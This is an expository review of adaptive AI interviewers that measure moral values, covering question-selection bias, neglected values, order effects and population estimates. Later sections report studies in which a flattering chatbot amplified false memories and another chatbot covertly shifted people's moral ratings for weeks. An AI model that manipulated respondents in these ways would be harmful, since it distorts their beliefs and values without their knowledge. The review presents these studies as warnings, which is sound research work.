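The interviewer can miss an interaction in the same way. Its model treats all loyalty dilemmas as equivalent, so if both were about money, her answers won't show that she stops being loyal when somebody gets hurt. Under the model's assumptions, it was efficient to stop asking about loyalty because one more answer would rarely have changed the conclusion.

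### Judgments that single comparisons miss

Some moral views are about the overall pattern of decisions. Someone who wants kidneys shared equally between two groups can't say who should get the next one without knowing who got the others. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that answers to separate comparisons can't reveal some views of this kind, however many questions a person answers.

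In one example, a person cares mainly about an equal division and slightly about her own family. Her answers to single comparisons show only the preference for family, so a program that learns from them infers that her family should get everything. An automated interviewer measuring loyalty and fairness could make the same mistake, and choosing better comparisons wouldn't help. It would have to ask about the whole policy, for example whether a manager should promote friends and strangers equally often.

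Respondents may also have to choose when they feel torn. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), in which each person talked through three kidney decisions. Of the 20 people, 18 showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard.

They then used BALD to choose questions for simulated people who were sometimes undecided. When undecided, they flipped a coin, went by their most important feature, or favoured the patient most like themselves. The program assumed they were weighing everything up as usual. Its estimates of their weights were off by 14–24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those estimates were nearly as good as possible on average, losing 0.5–2.6% of what was at stake, but in the worst single case they lost 17–39%.

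Estimates like these might predict everyday choices well enough, but they would be poor measures of how much weight someone gives to loyalty. The simulation did not include randomly selected questions for comparison, so it doesn't show whether adaptive selection makes this problem better or worse.

### Tests with real respondents

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) compared adaptive and random questions in a study of 193 online workers. Each question offered a choice between policies for allocating intensive care beds to Covid-19 patients. Each worker answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones, with three short puzzles between the two sets to clear their memory. About half answered the adaptive questions first. A program then recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and the worker chose between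 the two.

Of the 155 people with a preference, 94 chose the policy from the adaptive questions and 61 chose the one from the random questions. Another 38 people were indifferent, sometimes because both sets of answers led to the same policy.

This is encouraging, because adaptive questions did better even though real respondents surely broke, to some extent, the program's assumption that people add up 16 weighted features. But the program chose the question that would most improve the recommendation in the worst case, not the one with the highest expected information gain, and it allowed for some inconsistency in the answers. With only ten questions per method, respondents also had little time to change their minds. They took an average of 6.5 minutes over the whole survey, so they may not have thought very hard about any one choice.

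*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) used adaptive questions to find out which of four definitions of fairness best matched each person's judgments. Respondents saw two algorithms' predictions for ten people, along with the true outcomes, and said which algorithm was more discriminatory. The algorithms predicted crime in one scenario and skin cancer in the other, with 100 respondents each. The program asked at most 20 questions, choosing them with Golovin and colleagues' rule for separating pairs of hypotheses.

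Demographic parity, which requires an equal share of positive predictions in every group, matched 80% of respondents in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. For another 14% in the crime scenario and 24% in the cancer scenario, no definition reached a probability of 80%. When other definitions replaced demographic parity, the method could no longer confidently match most respondents to any definition. Letting the method leave people unclassified is therefore useful, because it can sometimes show that an interviewer's list of hypotheses is incomplete.

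A good match is weaker evidence that the list is right, because someone who just counts how many people in each group got a bad prediction would also match demographic parity, whatever she believes about fairness. The result may also depend on how the survey presents the choice. In a version that displayed the relevant statistics, demographic parity matched only 9 of 20 people in the cancer scenario but 17 of 20 in the crime scenario.

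Srivastava and colleagues estimate that random selection would need at least 600 questions to do what their method does with about 20. That comparison uses simulated respondents who follow the response model exactly, so it shows the benefit of adaptive selection only for cases where the model is right.

### Making the interview more robust

The interviewer could use a richer response model. With ten features, allowing every pair to interact adds 45 weights to the original ten, far too many to estimate separately in a short interview. Keswani and colleagues suggest including the interactions but keeping their weights at zero unless the answers indicate otherwise. They also suggest combining weighted sums with if-then rules, though it is difficult to choose questions efficiently for such a large family of models.

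*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds models from shortcuts that people describe using, such as thresholds and counting how many features favour each patient. These models predicted kidney decisions with high accuracy, but the paper does not cover how to choose questions. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) changes the selection rule by deriving a robust version of expected information gain for cases where the response model may be wrong.

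Another option is to let people say that they are undecided. This made learning much faster in Flanigan and Si's simulations. With a moderate amount of indecision, decisions based on 25 answers lost 0.03% of what was at stake, compared with 1.2% when respondents had to choose, even if their forced choices followed the program's assumptions perfectly. An "undecided" answer is informative because it shows that the two options are close. The simulated people were honest about being undecided, but real people might use the option to avoid thinking.

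Repeating questions can reveal both noise and change, and when the stakes are high, Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating them on different days. But a single changed answer is weak evidence of a change of mind. Suppose one respondent in ten has changed her mind and now answers differently 80% of the time, while the others answer differently 20% of the time. Then only 31% of those who give a different answer have changed their minds. Researchers can also use a language model to ask the respondent why she answered differently, which may be more informative than another repetition.

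The interviewer could also give less weight to older answers. In the loyalty and care example, this would gradually move the loyalty estimate back towards 50%, until loyalty questions became worth asking again. If every earlier answer lost 10% of its weight after each new question, loyalty questions would return at question 14, too late for a 12-question interview. With a 20% reduction, they would return at question 10. But all the answers together could then never count for more than five new ones, which would lose a lot of useful information if the respondent hasn't changed her mind.

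Mixing in some random questions is probably the simplest safeguard. If the interviewer chooses three of its last nine questions at random from the two topics, it has a 7 in 8 chance of asking about loyalty again at least once. One answer against loyalty would lower the estimate from 94% to 80%, which would raise the expected gain of another loyalty question from 0.07 to 0.18 bits. That is enough to make loyalty a candidate topic again under the adaptive rule, so even one random question can help. Neither the simulations nor the two human trials tested such a mixture.

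## How the choice of questions can bias the result

An adaptive interviewer chooses questions based on each person's earlier answers, so different people get different questions. If every choice depends only on recorded answers, and the response model is right, how the program chose its questions does not affect the score.

### Why the selection rule cancels

Let ξₜ be question number t, yₜ the answer to it, and hₜ₋₁ the record of everything before it. For a respondent with latent value θ, the probability of a whole interview of n questions is

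p(interview | θ) = [p(ξ₁) × p(ξ₂ | h₁) × … × p(ξₙ | hₙ₋₁)] × [p(y₁ | θ, ξ₁) × … × p(yₙ | θ, ξₙ)].

The first bracket is the probability that the program would ask these questions. It doesn't contain θ, because the program reacts only to the record. When the interviewer multiplies the prior by this expression and rescales, the first bracket is the same for every θ and cancels:

p(θ | interview) ∝ p(θ) × p(y₁ | θ, ξ₁) × … × p(yₙ | θ, ξₙ).

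If the respondent who thought it was wrong to report a brother's tax fraud also thinks it wrong to refuse a sister a false alibi, the probability that she has high loyalty is 67%. The probability would be the same if a researcher had given everyone both questions on a printed form.

Test statisticians reach the same conclusion by treating unasked questions as missing data. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* uses the statistician Donald Rubin's concepts to work out when the reason for a missing answer is "ignorable", meaning the analysis can leave that reason out. The paper covers adaptive testing, time limits and tasks that examinees choose themselves.

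If the prior matches the population, the people whom the program places at +1 have an average true position of +1. But a very loyal respondent will still tend to get an estimate nearer the middle than her true position, because the program combines her answers with the prior.

The argument fails if researchers average the raw answers, if the response model is wrong, if the interviewer chose questions using cues it didn't record, or if earlier questions changed later answers.

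### Averaging raw answers

When an adaptive test matches yes-or-no items to each respondent's position, everyone agrees with about half of them. A respondent at +1.5 gets demanding statements, such as the one about lying in court, and a respondent at 0 gets milder ones. Counting how often each agrees would make the two look equally loyal. The response model avoids this by accounting for each statement's location.

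*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) studies the same problem in machine learning, where programs often estimate a model's average error from examples they selected themselves. Its solution gives more weight to examples the program was less likely to choose. For a single question from a bank of N questions, the weight is 1/(N × q), where q is the probability of choosing that question.

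Suppose a respondent would give the loyal answer to eight of ten dilemmas, and the program favours the other two. It picks each of those two with a probability of 40%, and each of the other eight with a probability of 2.5%. Her first answer will then be loyal only 20% of the time, although she would give the loyal answer to 80% of the dilemmas. The weights are 0.25 for the two favoured dilemmas and 4 for the rest. If a loyal answer counts as 1 and any other as 0, the weighted answer averages 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is correct. But in any one interview the weighted first answer is either 4 or 0, so the correction is useful only when there are many answers.

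The weights also can't remove the bias if the program always asks the top-scoring question, because the other questions then have no chance of being asked. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking a question at random some of the time, or giving every question a probability that rises with its score.

In the paper's experiments, weighting to correct the bias improved linear regression but could make neural networks worse, because the bias helped the networks generalize. A loyalty scale with only a few parameters probably behaves more like the regression. Weighting is mainly useful for figures that don't depend on a response model, such as the share of dilemmas in which someone takes the loyal side.

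### The dispute over adaptive conjoint surveys

Market researchers have argued about a similar bias in conjoint analysis, a method that infers how much people value each feature of a product from how they compare whole products. Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a widely used program, shows a respondent two products that it predicts she will like about equally and asks how much she prefers one to the other. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argue that choosing pairs this way inflates the estimated values of features, and inflates the small ones proportionally more.

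The same thing can happen with two values. Suppose a respondent's true weights are 30 for loyalty and 20 for fairness. The program first asks how much more she cares about loyalty than fairness, and her answer is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. It then asks directly about whichever value seems less important based on that answer. For simplicity, assume she answers this second question without error.

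| Error in the first answer | Difference she states | Value measured next | Estimate for loyalty | Estimate for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 30 | Fairness | 50 | 20 |
| −20 | −10 | Loyalty | 30 | 40 |
| Average | 10 | – | 40 | 30 |

On average, the estimate is too high by a third for loyalty and by half for fairness. If the program had always measured fairness second, the averages would have been correct. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. The pair that looks most evenly balanced is usually less balanced than it looks, just as the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize.

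In a simulation, 1,000 respondents had identical weights, ranging from 10 for the least important feature to 100 for the most important. Adaptive questions produced estimates of 11.8 and 111.6 for those two features. The bias disappeared when the simulated respondents answered the same questions with new random errors. In a study of real people's preferences for laptop bags, 80 people got adaptive questions and 88 got fixed ones. The estimated weights were 42% larger on average in the adaptive group, and the estimated value of a handle was $27.91, compared with $15.54 in the fixed group. But the two groups were different people, and the gap was much larger than in the simulation, so the winner's curse probably doesn't explain all of it.

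Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007) replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* with the likelihood argument that, once the data have been collected, a Bayesian analysis can ignore how the program chose its questions.

The two papers mean different things by bias. Hauser and Toubia ask where the estimates would fall on average if the same person were interviewed many times, while Liu and colleagues ask what to conclude from the one interview that took place. The answers in the first row of the table fit two kinds of person: someone with a loyalty of 30 whose first answer was 20 too high, and someone with a loyalty of 70 whose first answer was 20 too low. The estimate of 50, halfway between them, is sensible only if both kinds are equally common. If a loyalty of 70 is rare, a Bayesian interviewer would give an estimate close to 30.

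The Bayesian defence therefore holds only if the prior is good and the analysis includes all the data that guided the selection. Adaptive Conjoint Analysis chooses its pairs partly from importance ratings that people give at the start, so the defence doesn't cover an analysis that uses only the pairs.

A values interview can avoid the rule that caused this problem. Hauser and Toubia found no significant bias in an adaptive survey where people chose a product instead of rating how much they preferred it. They also cite a bias of at most 1% for a method that targets whatever is most uncertain. Selection by expected information gain (EIG) seems closer to that method than to a search for near-ties.

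### Wrong models and unrecorded cues

If the response model is wrong, the second bracket of the formula is wrong, and the error depends on which questions the program chose. Suppose a respondent is devoted to her family and indifferent to her country, but the model has a single loyalty scale. Her loyalty score would be well above average if the program asked six questions about family, and well below if it asked six about her country. A fixed form would misdescribe her too, but at least it would ask everyone the same mixture of questions.

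Unrecorded cues are a particular risk when a language model chooses the questions, because it may react to a respondent's name, dialect or small talk. Suppose half of all respondents are strongly loyal, and the model, influenced by their small talk, asks 80% of the strongly loyal people and 20% of the others the question about lying in court. Being asked the question is then itself evidence of loyalty, so the first bracket depends on θ and no longer cancels.

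Suppose 60% of strongly loyal people answer yes to this question, compared with 20% of the others. If a respondent says yes, a program that ignores the cue gives her a 75% chance of being strongly loyal, when the correct figure is 92%. The error does more harm if researchers use these interviews to calibrate the question. Of the people who were asked it, 52% said yes, but only 40% would have if everyone had been asked, so the question seems easier to agree with than it is.

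*Violations of ignorability in computerized adaptive testing* (Glas, 2006) found the same pattern through analysis and simulations. Using outside information to select items biased the estimates of item and population parameters, but it did not greatly bias individual scores when the item parameters were already known. An interviewer that learns its response model from its own past interviews is therefore more prone to bias than one that uses a calibrated item bank.

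Glas found the same for tests that let people change earlier answers. The program chose its later questions using the original answer, so a record that keeps only the revised one omits information that guided the selection. An interview that covers several values can have this problem too. Han and Guo, in *Impact of Violation of the Missing-at-Random Assumption*, warn that the usual assumption about missing answers may not hold when an adaptive test measures several traits. If answers about fairness helped decide which loyalty questions to ask, it is safest to score both values together.

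### Neglected values look average

Even an interviewer that meets all these conditions can mislead if it asks about some values much more than others. Suppose each answer equals the respondent's true position plus a random error with a variance of 1, and the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After n questions, the expected estimate is n/(n + 1) times the respondent's true position. The table is for someone whose true position is 1.5.

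| Questions about the value | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

Suppose she is at 1.5 on care, fairness and loyalty alike, and the interviewer asks eight questions about care, one about fairness and none about loyalty. Her profile would be 1.33, 0.75 and 0. She would seem to put care far above loyalty only because the interviewer never asked about loyalty. Three questions about each would give 1.13 for all three values, which is still too low but correctly shows that she holds them equally.

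The standard errors reveal the problem, since a standard error of 1 for loyalty means the interviewer has learned nothing about it. Readers can be misled when someone reports only the estimates, or when a language model turns them into a sentence such as "She has a moderate regard for loyalty."

If the program uses correlations between values, its estimate for a neglected value moves from the average toward what is typical of people with similar answers about other values. With a correlation of 0.5 between care and loyalty, eight answers about care would move the loyalty estimate to 0.67, even for a respondent who cares deeply about suffering and doesn't value loyalty at all.

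### How a language model decides what to neglect

Selecting questions by EIG would not by itself cause this neglect. In the example, the first question about any value has an expected gain of 0.5 bits and a ninth question about care has only 0.08, so the rule would select a question about loyalty long before a ninth about care.

The choice of questions can bias the result if the interviewer starts out too confident about loyalty. Suppose a language model assumes that nearly everyone has average loyalty, using a prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1. The first loyalty question then has an expected gain of only 0.06 bits, so the program would ask 11 questions about care first. Even after eight answers about loyalty, the expected estimate for someone whose true loyalty is 1.5 would be only 0.63.

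Language models do tend to be overconfident in this way, so Choudhury and colleagues designed BED-LLM to prompt for varied descriptions and weight them equally. The model's assumptions about people can also limit which questions it writes. In one version of BED-LLM, the model is given its current list of descriptions and writes questions that would split the list into roughly equal groups. Choudhury and colleagues note that these questions may fit the list too closely. If every description treats loyalty as loyalty to family, the model is unlikely to write a question about loyalty to a country or an employer. The EIG calculation can't correct this because it only ranks the questions the model has written.

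### Tests of AI interviewers' topics and wording

Few studies have tested whether AI interviewers choose topics evenly or word their questions neutrally. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly evaluated what automated interviews produce, such as how informative the answers are. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated an AI interviewer's impartiality above the midpoint of the scale, but respondents can't easily tell which topics an interviewer has left out.

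In the most direct test, *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) built an interviewer that keeps track of which topics it has covered and compared it with four others. The interviews were about AI at work, with language models playing 200 workers, and all five interviewers had the same guide of 48 subtopics. The SparkMe interviewer reached an average coverage score of 0.977 out of 1, while the others ranged from 0.643 to 0.930. The weakest improved to 0.918 with a different underlying model. An AI interviewer may therefore skip much of what researchers tell it to cover, and how much it skips depends on both its design and the model it uses.

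They then tested wording in interviews with 70 real workers, half of whom talked to SparkMe and half to MimiTalk, the strongest of the other systems. Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research rated 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them. SparkMe scored 3.75 out of 5 for avoiding questions that imposed the interviewer's assumptions, and MimiTalk scored 4.20, a difference that could be due to chance. But the experts commented that SparkMe sometimes asked long, heavily framed questions, while MimiTalk's were generally shorter and more neutral. They rated SparkMe clearly higher for following up on what people said, so there may be a trade-off between probing and neutrality.

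Anugraha and colleagues also had a language model check every question for leading wording, and it put only five questions from the two systems in its lowest category. But they merged the top three of the five categories, so the check would mostly miss mild framing.

Planning ahead can steer a conversation, as one of SparkMe's simulated interviews shows. SparkMe predicted that asking a legal worker about deliberately using AI's mistakes would produce interesting answers. The answers differed from the prediction, but SparkMe kept to the same theme. A values interviewer that predicts an interesting conflict between loyalty and fairness could likewise keep asking about it when the person feels no such conflict.

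Phone interviews may have similar problems. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI phone interviews had fewer unanswered questions than web forms but a higher risk of leading wording.

### Questions that change the answers

Leading questions can change what people believe as well as what they say. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a video of a robbery. Some then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One question mentioned the robbers' car, although the robbers had arrived on foot.

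| How people got the questions | False memories, same day | False memories, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model that praised their answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so the chat format alone probably wasn't the problem. The language model did more harm because the researchers had told it to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them. An interviewer can make a similar mistake without asking leading questions, for example by saying "It's admirable that you stand by your family," which rewards one answer just before the next question. The experiment tested memory, though, and values may respond differently.

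The order of questions can matter even when each one is neutral. In the standard example from moral psychology, the trolley problem, people who first consider pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others are then less likely to approve of diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Keswani and colleagues note that active learning assumes, among other things, that question order doesn't affect answers, and their simulations of unstable preferences show how this assumption can fail.

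With a fixed questionnaire, researchers can ask everyone the questions in the same order, so order effects distort comparisons between people less. In an adaptive interview, the order depends on each person's answers. Suppose the program presents the dilemma about the nurse whose friend injures patients only to people who first gave a loyal answer, and that hearing it lowers the chance of a loyal answer to the next question by 10 percentage points. If 70% of these people would otherwise have given another loyal answer, compared with 40% of everyone else, the measured rates will be 60% and 40%, so a real difference of 30 points will appear to be 20.

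A response model could correct for order effects by including the earlier questions, and the selection rule would then cancel out again. But researchers would first have to measure those effects by giving people the same questions in different orders, which takes a lot of data when the item bank is large.

A conversation can also shift a moral judgment for weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. It argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four acts, participants talked to a second chatbot about non-moral subjects.

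| What the chatbot did | Rating before | Rating straight after | Rating two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about non-moral subjects (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that the participants didn't notice the persuasion. The effects on how severely people wanted to punish the acts were small and inconsistent.

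The persuasion always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings also tend to drift when people give them a second time. The control condition is a poor check for this drift because it averages high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation.

This chatbot tried to persuade people, so the study doesn't show that ordinary interviews change people's values. The unchanged ratings in the control condition don't show that ordinary interviews are harmless either, because the second chatbot avoided moral subjects. A test of ordinary interviews would have an interviewer ask neutral questions about the acts and then measure whether the ratings had changed. Until someone runs that test, the study is mainly a warning about interviewers that argue with people or play devil's advocate to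 draw them out.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest way to avoid neglecting a value is to set a quota of questions for each one, which test developers call content balancing. A quota can sacrifice very little information. Suppose an interview has nine questions and the same prior as before, and the loyalty questions have an error variance of 4 instead of 1. Selecting purely by EIG would result in four questions about care, four about fairness and one about loyalty, for a total gain of 2.48 bits. Three questions about each would gain 2.40 bits, only 3% less. For someone whose true loyalty score is 1.5, the quota would raise the expected estimate from 0.30 to 0.64.

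That is still well below her estimate for care, because the loyalty questions are noisier. Measuring all three values equally well would take four times as many questions about loyalty as about each of the others. A better quota would set a minimum precision for each value instead of a number of questions, but that could make the interview much longer. Quotas also protect only the values that researchers thought to list.

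A second safeguard, called exposure control, limits how often the program uses each question. Exams use it mainly to stop questions from leaking. In a values interview, it keeps one badly translated or oddly worded question from affecting everyone's score. Suppose the best question has a discrimination of 2, the next best has 1.5, and only a quarter of respondents may get the best one. The rest get the next best, which provides 0.56 units of information instead of 1. Averaged over all respondents, this reduces the information from that step of the interview by about a third. The program can also limit how many questions it asks one person about the same story, to avoid counting the same evidence several times.

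Anchor items are questions that the program asks everyone or picks at random, regardless of the adaptive rule. If everyone gets them at the start, researchers can compare the answers directly, because no adaptive questions came before them. Anchor items are less informative for people far from the average. Suppose an interview has nine questions, each with a discrimination of 1.5. If the program could match all nine perfectly to a respondent at 1.5, the standard error would be 0.41. If three of the nine were anchor items located at 0, it would be 0.45.

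Random items are better for detecting neglect, because they can cover subjects the program would otherwise skip. Random selection also gives every question some chance of being asked, as Farquhar and colleagues' weights require. If the program picks its first question at random one time in ten, no first answer gets a weight above 10. But about one question in ten will be less informative than it could have been.

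A selection log records which questions the interviewer considered, how it scored them, the probability of each choice, and everything it knew about the respondent at the time. A complete log includes cues that would otherwise go unrecorded, and other researchers can use it to check which values the interviewer neglected. Publishing the log could expose private matters, such as a crime committed by the respondent's brother, and let future respondents prepare their answers. Publishing only the number of questions about each value would avoid most of these problems, but outsiders could not reanalyse the interviews. When a language model writes its own questions, the log must also include their exact wording. *AInterviewer* (2026) warns that limited control over wording can make interviews hard to compare.

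The last safeguard is to let respondents raise topics themselves, which can uncover values that neither the researchers nor the model had considered. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, AI-led interviews brought out considerations and lines of reasoning that a comprehensive standard questionnaire had missed. But Anugraha and colleagues found that new topics take time. When their interviewer gave no weight to new topics, it covered the planned ones more efficiently.

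Letting respondents choose topics also complicates the scoring, because their choices depend on their values. Suppose half of all people are strongly loyal, and 40% of strongly loyal people would bring up loyalty unprompted, compared with 10% of everyone else. Someone who brings it up then has an 80% chance of being strongly loyal before answering any questions about it, and someone who doesn't has a 40% chance. Using this evidence requires a model of who raises which topics, and the model has to account for talkative people raising more of everything. It is easier to finish the scored questions first and then ask whether the interview missed anything important, so that the answer can't affect which scored questions the respondent gets.

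## From single interviews to a population baseline

A developer who wants to adjust an AI model's moral preferences to those of a population needs to know how values vary across that population. Suppose an AI interviewer has questioned thousands of people about care, fairness and loyalty, using different questions for each person, and then estimates each person's loyalty from their answers. If the prior matches the population, the average of these estimates will be close to the population's average, but their spread will be smaller than the population's.

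### Why individual estimates hide disagreement

Each estimate is pulled towards the prior, and the pull is stronger after a short interview. Jewsbury (2026), in *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments*, uses the exact relationship:

variance of the estimates = variance of the population − average variance of the posteriors.

The table applies this to a population whose true loyalty has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As in the earlier example, each answer equals the respondent's true loyalty plus a random error with a variance of 1. People whose true loyalty is above 1.5 count as strongly loyal, and they make up 6.7% of the population.

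| Questions per person | Standard deviation of estimates | Strongly loyal, by estimates | Strongly loyal, by average raw answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.7% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| 8 | 0.94 | 5.6% | 7.9% |

When each person answers only one question, strong loyalty looks a quarter as common as it really is, and an AI model adjusted to these estimates would treat it as a fringe view. Raw answers make strong loyalty look more common than it is, because random errors add to the real differences between people.

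Uneven interview lengths can also make similar groups look different. If younger people typically answer eight questions and older people give up after one, the older group will seem much more united, even if both groups are equally divided.

### Draws from each posterior

One correction is to replace each person's estimate with a value drawn at random from their posterior. After one question in the example, the estimates have a variance of 0.5 across people, and each person's posterior also has a variance of 0.5. These variances add, so the draws have a variance of 1, the same as the population.

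Test statisticians call such draws plausible values. von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy, in *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, illustrate them with 20 simulated basketball players who take ten free throws each. The players' true success rates had a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points. The standard deviation was 17.6 for their raw scores and 5.0 for estimates that combined those scores with the players' school average. Two sets of plausible values came much closer to the true figure, at 10.1 and 10.0.

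A single draw is a poor score for an individual, so analysts usually draw five sets, calculate the population figure from each, and average the five results. Averaging each person's five draws first would bring back most of the shrinkage.

The draws also depend on the prior. *What can we learn from plausible values* points out that draws from the correct posteriors recover the population's distribution, but that in practice nobody knows the correct prior. If the interviewer in the example wrongly assumed a standard deviation of 0.5, the draws after one question per person would mostly reproduce that assumption, with a standard deviation of 0.53.

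### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model avoids this by estimating the population's mean and spread from everyone's answers together. It adds a population model to the response model, to describe how the latent value θᵢ varies from person to person:

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, σ²).

To fit the model, a program starts with a guess for μ and σ and calculates every person's posterior. It then sets μ to the average of the estimates, and σ² to the variance of the estimates plus the average posterior variance. It repeats these steps until μ and σ all but stop changing. In the example, with a large sample, σ rises from a starting guess of 0.5 to 0.53 after one pass, 0.85 after ten and 0.99 after twenty.

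The population model needs to include any groups that researchers want to compare. Suppose two regions have average loyalties of +0.5 and −0.5, but the interviewer uses one prior for everybody. After one question each, the estimated averages would be +0.25 and −0.25. Draws wouldn't help, because they would only vary randomly around the same estimates. Giving each region its own mean in the model would recover the full difference. NCES's *Using Population-Structure Model Parameters to Create Plausible Values* describes a similar approach in the US national school assessment, which combines item response theory with a model of the student population before drawing plausible values.

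Individual interviews can be very short when the goal is to estimate a group average. Jewsbury resampled the mathematics answers of 9,542 American eighth-graders and estimated group averages without scoring any student. Even with one item per student, the average error was never more than 0.01 on a scale where the standard deviation is about 1. In simulations, 1,000 people answering one item each gave a more precise average than 100 people answering 40 each.

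This weakens the case for adaptive selection when only the average matters. The items in Jewsbury's main simulated bank have a discrimination of 1.7 in the notation used earlier. With five of these items per person, the paper's approximate formula implies that even a program that matched every item perfectly to every respondent would need only about 15% fewer people than random selection. Most of the uncertainty comes from which people happen to be in the sample, and better questions can't reduce that.

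Jewsbury's results assume calibrated items, randomly assigned questions and a population that follows a normal curve. Adaptive questions should also work if the response model is right and the analysis includes everything that guided the selection, but Jewsbury didn't test them. The assumption of a normal curve is a bigger worry for moral values. If a population consists of one camp that puts family first and another that rejects favouritism, the model will fit a single group with a wide spread. With one question per person, the data can do little to correct that error.

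An interviewer can also choose its questions to learn about the population from the start. In *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, Fukuda and Inoue (2026) choose questions by their expected information gain (EIG) about the share of the population that would pick each option. Each question offers a few of the options, and the program multiplies the question's EIG by the chance that people will answer it.

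Fukuda and Inoue's response model assumes that people choose between any two options in proportion to their overall shares, which can fail when a population is divided. Suppose 40% of people put loyalty first, 30% care and 30% fairness. The model predicts an even split between care and fairness when loyalty isn't an option. But if everyone who puts loyalty first puts care second, the real split is 70 to 30. Fukuda and Inoue tested their method only in simulations.

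### Choosing whom to ask

*Whom to Query for What* chooses which people to ask as well as which questions. Its method combines a language model trained on past respondents' answers, as in Wang and colleagues' work, with a graph neural network. The graph neural network represents people, demographic groups and possible answers as points in a network, and links each person to her groups and known answers. It then passes information along the links, so that people with similar backgrounds and opinions end up with similar representations.

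Each round has four steps:

1. The language model picks the question with the highest EIG about a set of target questions, added up over the whole population.
2. The program sorts people into clusters by their representations and asks the person at the centre of each cluster.
3. The graph network predicts everyone else's answer.
4. The program adds both the real and the predicted answers to its records and starts the next round.

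The researchers replayed recorded answers from three American surveys. They trained the models on people from the South and tested them on people from the West, with 20 questions to choose from and five targets. The table shows results for two of the surveys after four rounds. The Cooperative Election Study data contain 3,326 people's positions for or against 30 policies. The Pew Research Center data contain 2,368 people's answers to 30 questions with three to five options. The "hardest 5%" are the people whose own answers most improved the predictions about them.

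| Who answers each round | Election study, everyone | Election study, hardest 5% | Pew, everyone | Pew, hardest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76.0% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 16.8% |
| 30%, at random | 78.4% | 61.7% | 48.0% | 37.7% |
| 30%, chosen | 79.0% | 69.0% | 48.4% | 41.5% |
| 50%, at random | 79.3% | 72.0% | 49.0% | 46.5% |
| 50%, chosen | 80.1% | 82.6% | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| Everyone | 80.6% | 90.9% | 50.7% | 72.0% |

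Choosing respondents improved overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it improved accuracy by 4 to 11 points for the 5% of people who were hardest to predict. Their demographic group predicts their views poorly, so a baseline built from demographics alone would misrepresent them most. Planning several rounds ahead made almost no difference to overall accuracy.

The paper measures how well the method predicts individual answers, which is different from how well it describes disagreement. Suppose 70% of a demographic group supports a policy. Predicting that every member supports it is the most accurate guess, but it would make the group look unanimous. Drawing each missing answer at random, with a 70% chance of support, would get more individuals wrong but preserve the split, so it is the better choice for a developer who wants a population baseline.

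### Letting respondents write the items

All these methods start from questions that researchers wrote. Velez (2024), in *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys*, lets respondents supply them. The main study started with a bank of eight topics from Gallup's polls, which grew during the survey. Each of the 820 American respondents described an issue that mattered to them. GPT-4 turned each description into a short topic and filtered out irrelevant topics and near-duplicates. Respondents then rated the importance of their own issue and eight others on a five-point scale.

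A bandit algorithm decided which topics to show. These algorithms are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because the problem resembles that of a gambler dividing her coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines she has hardly tried. Velez used a version called Gaussian Thompson sampling, which keeps a normal distribution for each topic's average rating, draws a random value from each distribution, and favours the topics with the highest draws. For example, a new topic with an average of 3.9 and a standard error of 0.5 will get a higher draw than a topic with an average of 4.2 and a standard error of 0.1 about 28% of the time. If more ratings leave the new topic's average at 3.9 but reduce its standard error to 0.1, this falls to about 2%.

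The highest-rated topics included the cost of living and the affordability of healthcare. Respondents also gave high ratings to some topics that standard lists would probably omit, such as privacy protections and the transparency of political candidates. Two of Gallup's topics, "Race Relations" and "Ethics, Moral, and Family Decline", were among the lower-rated ones.

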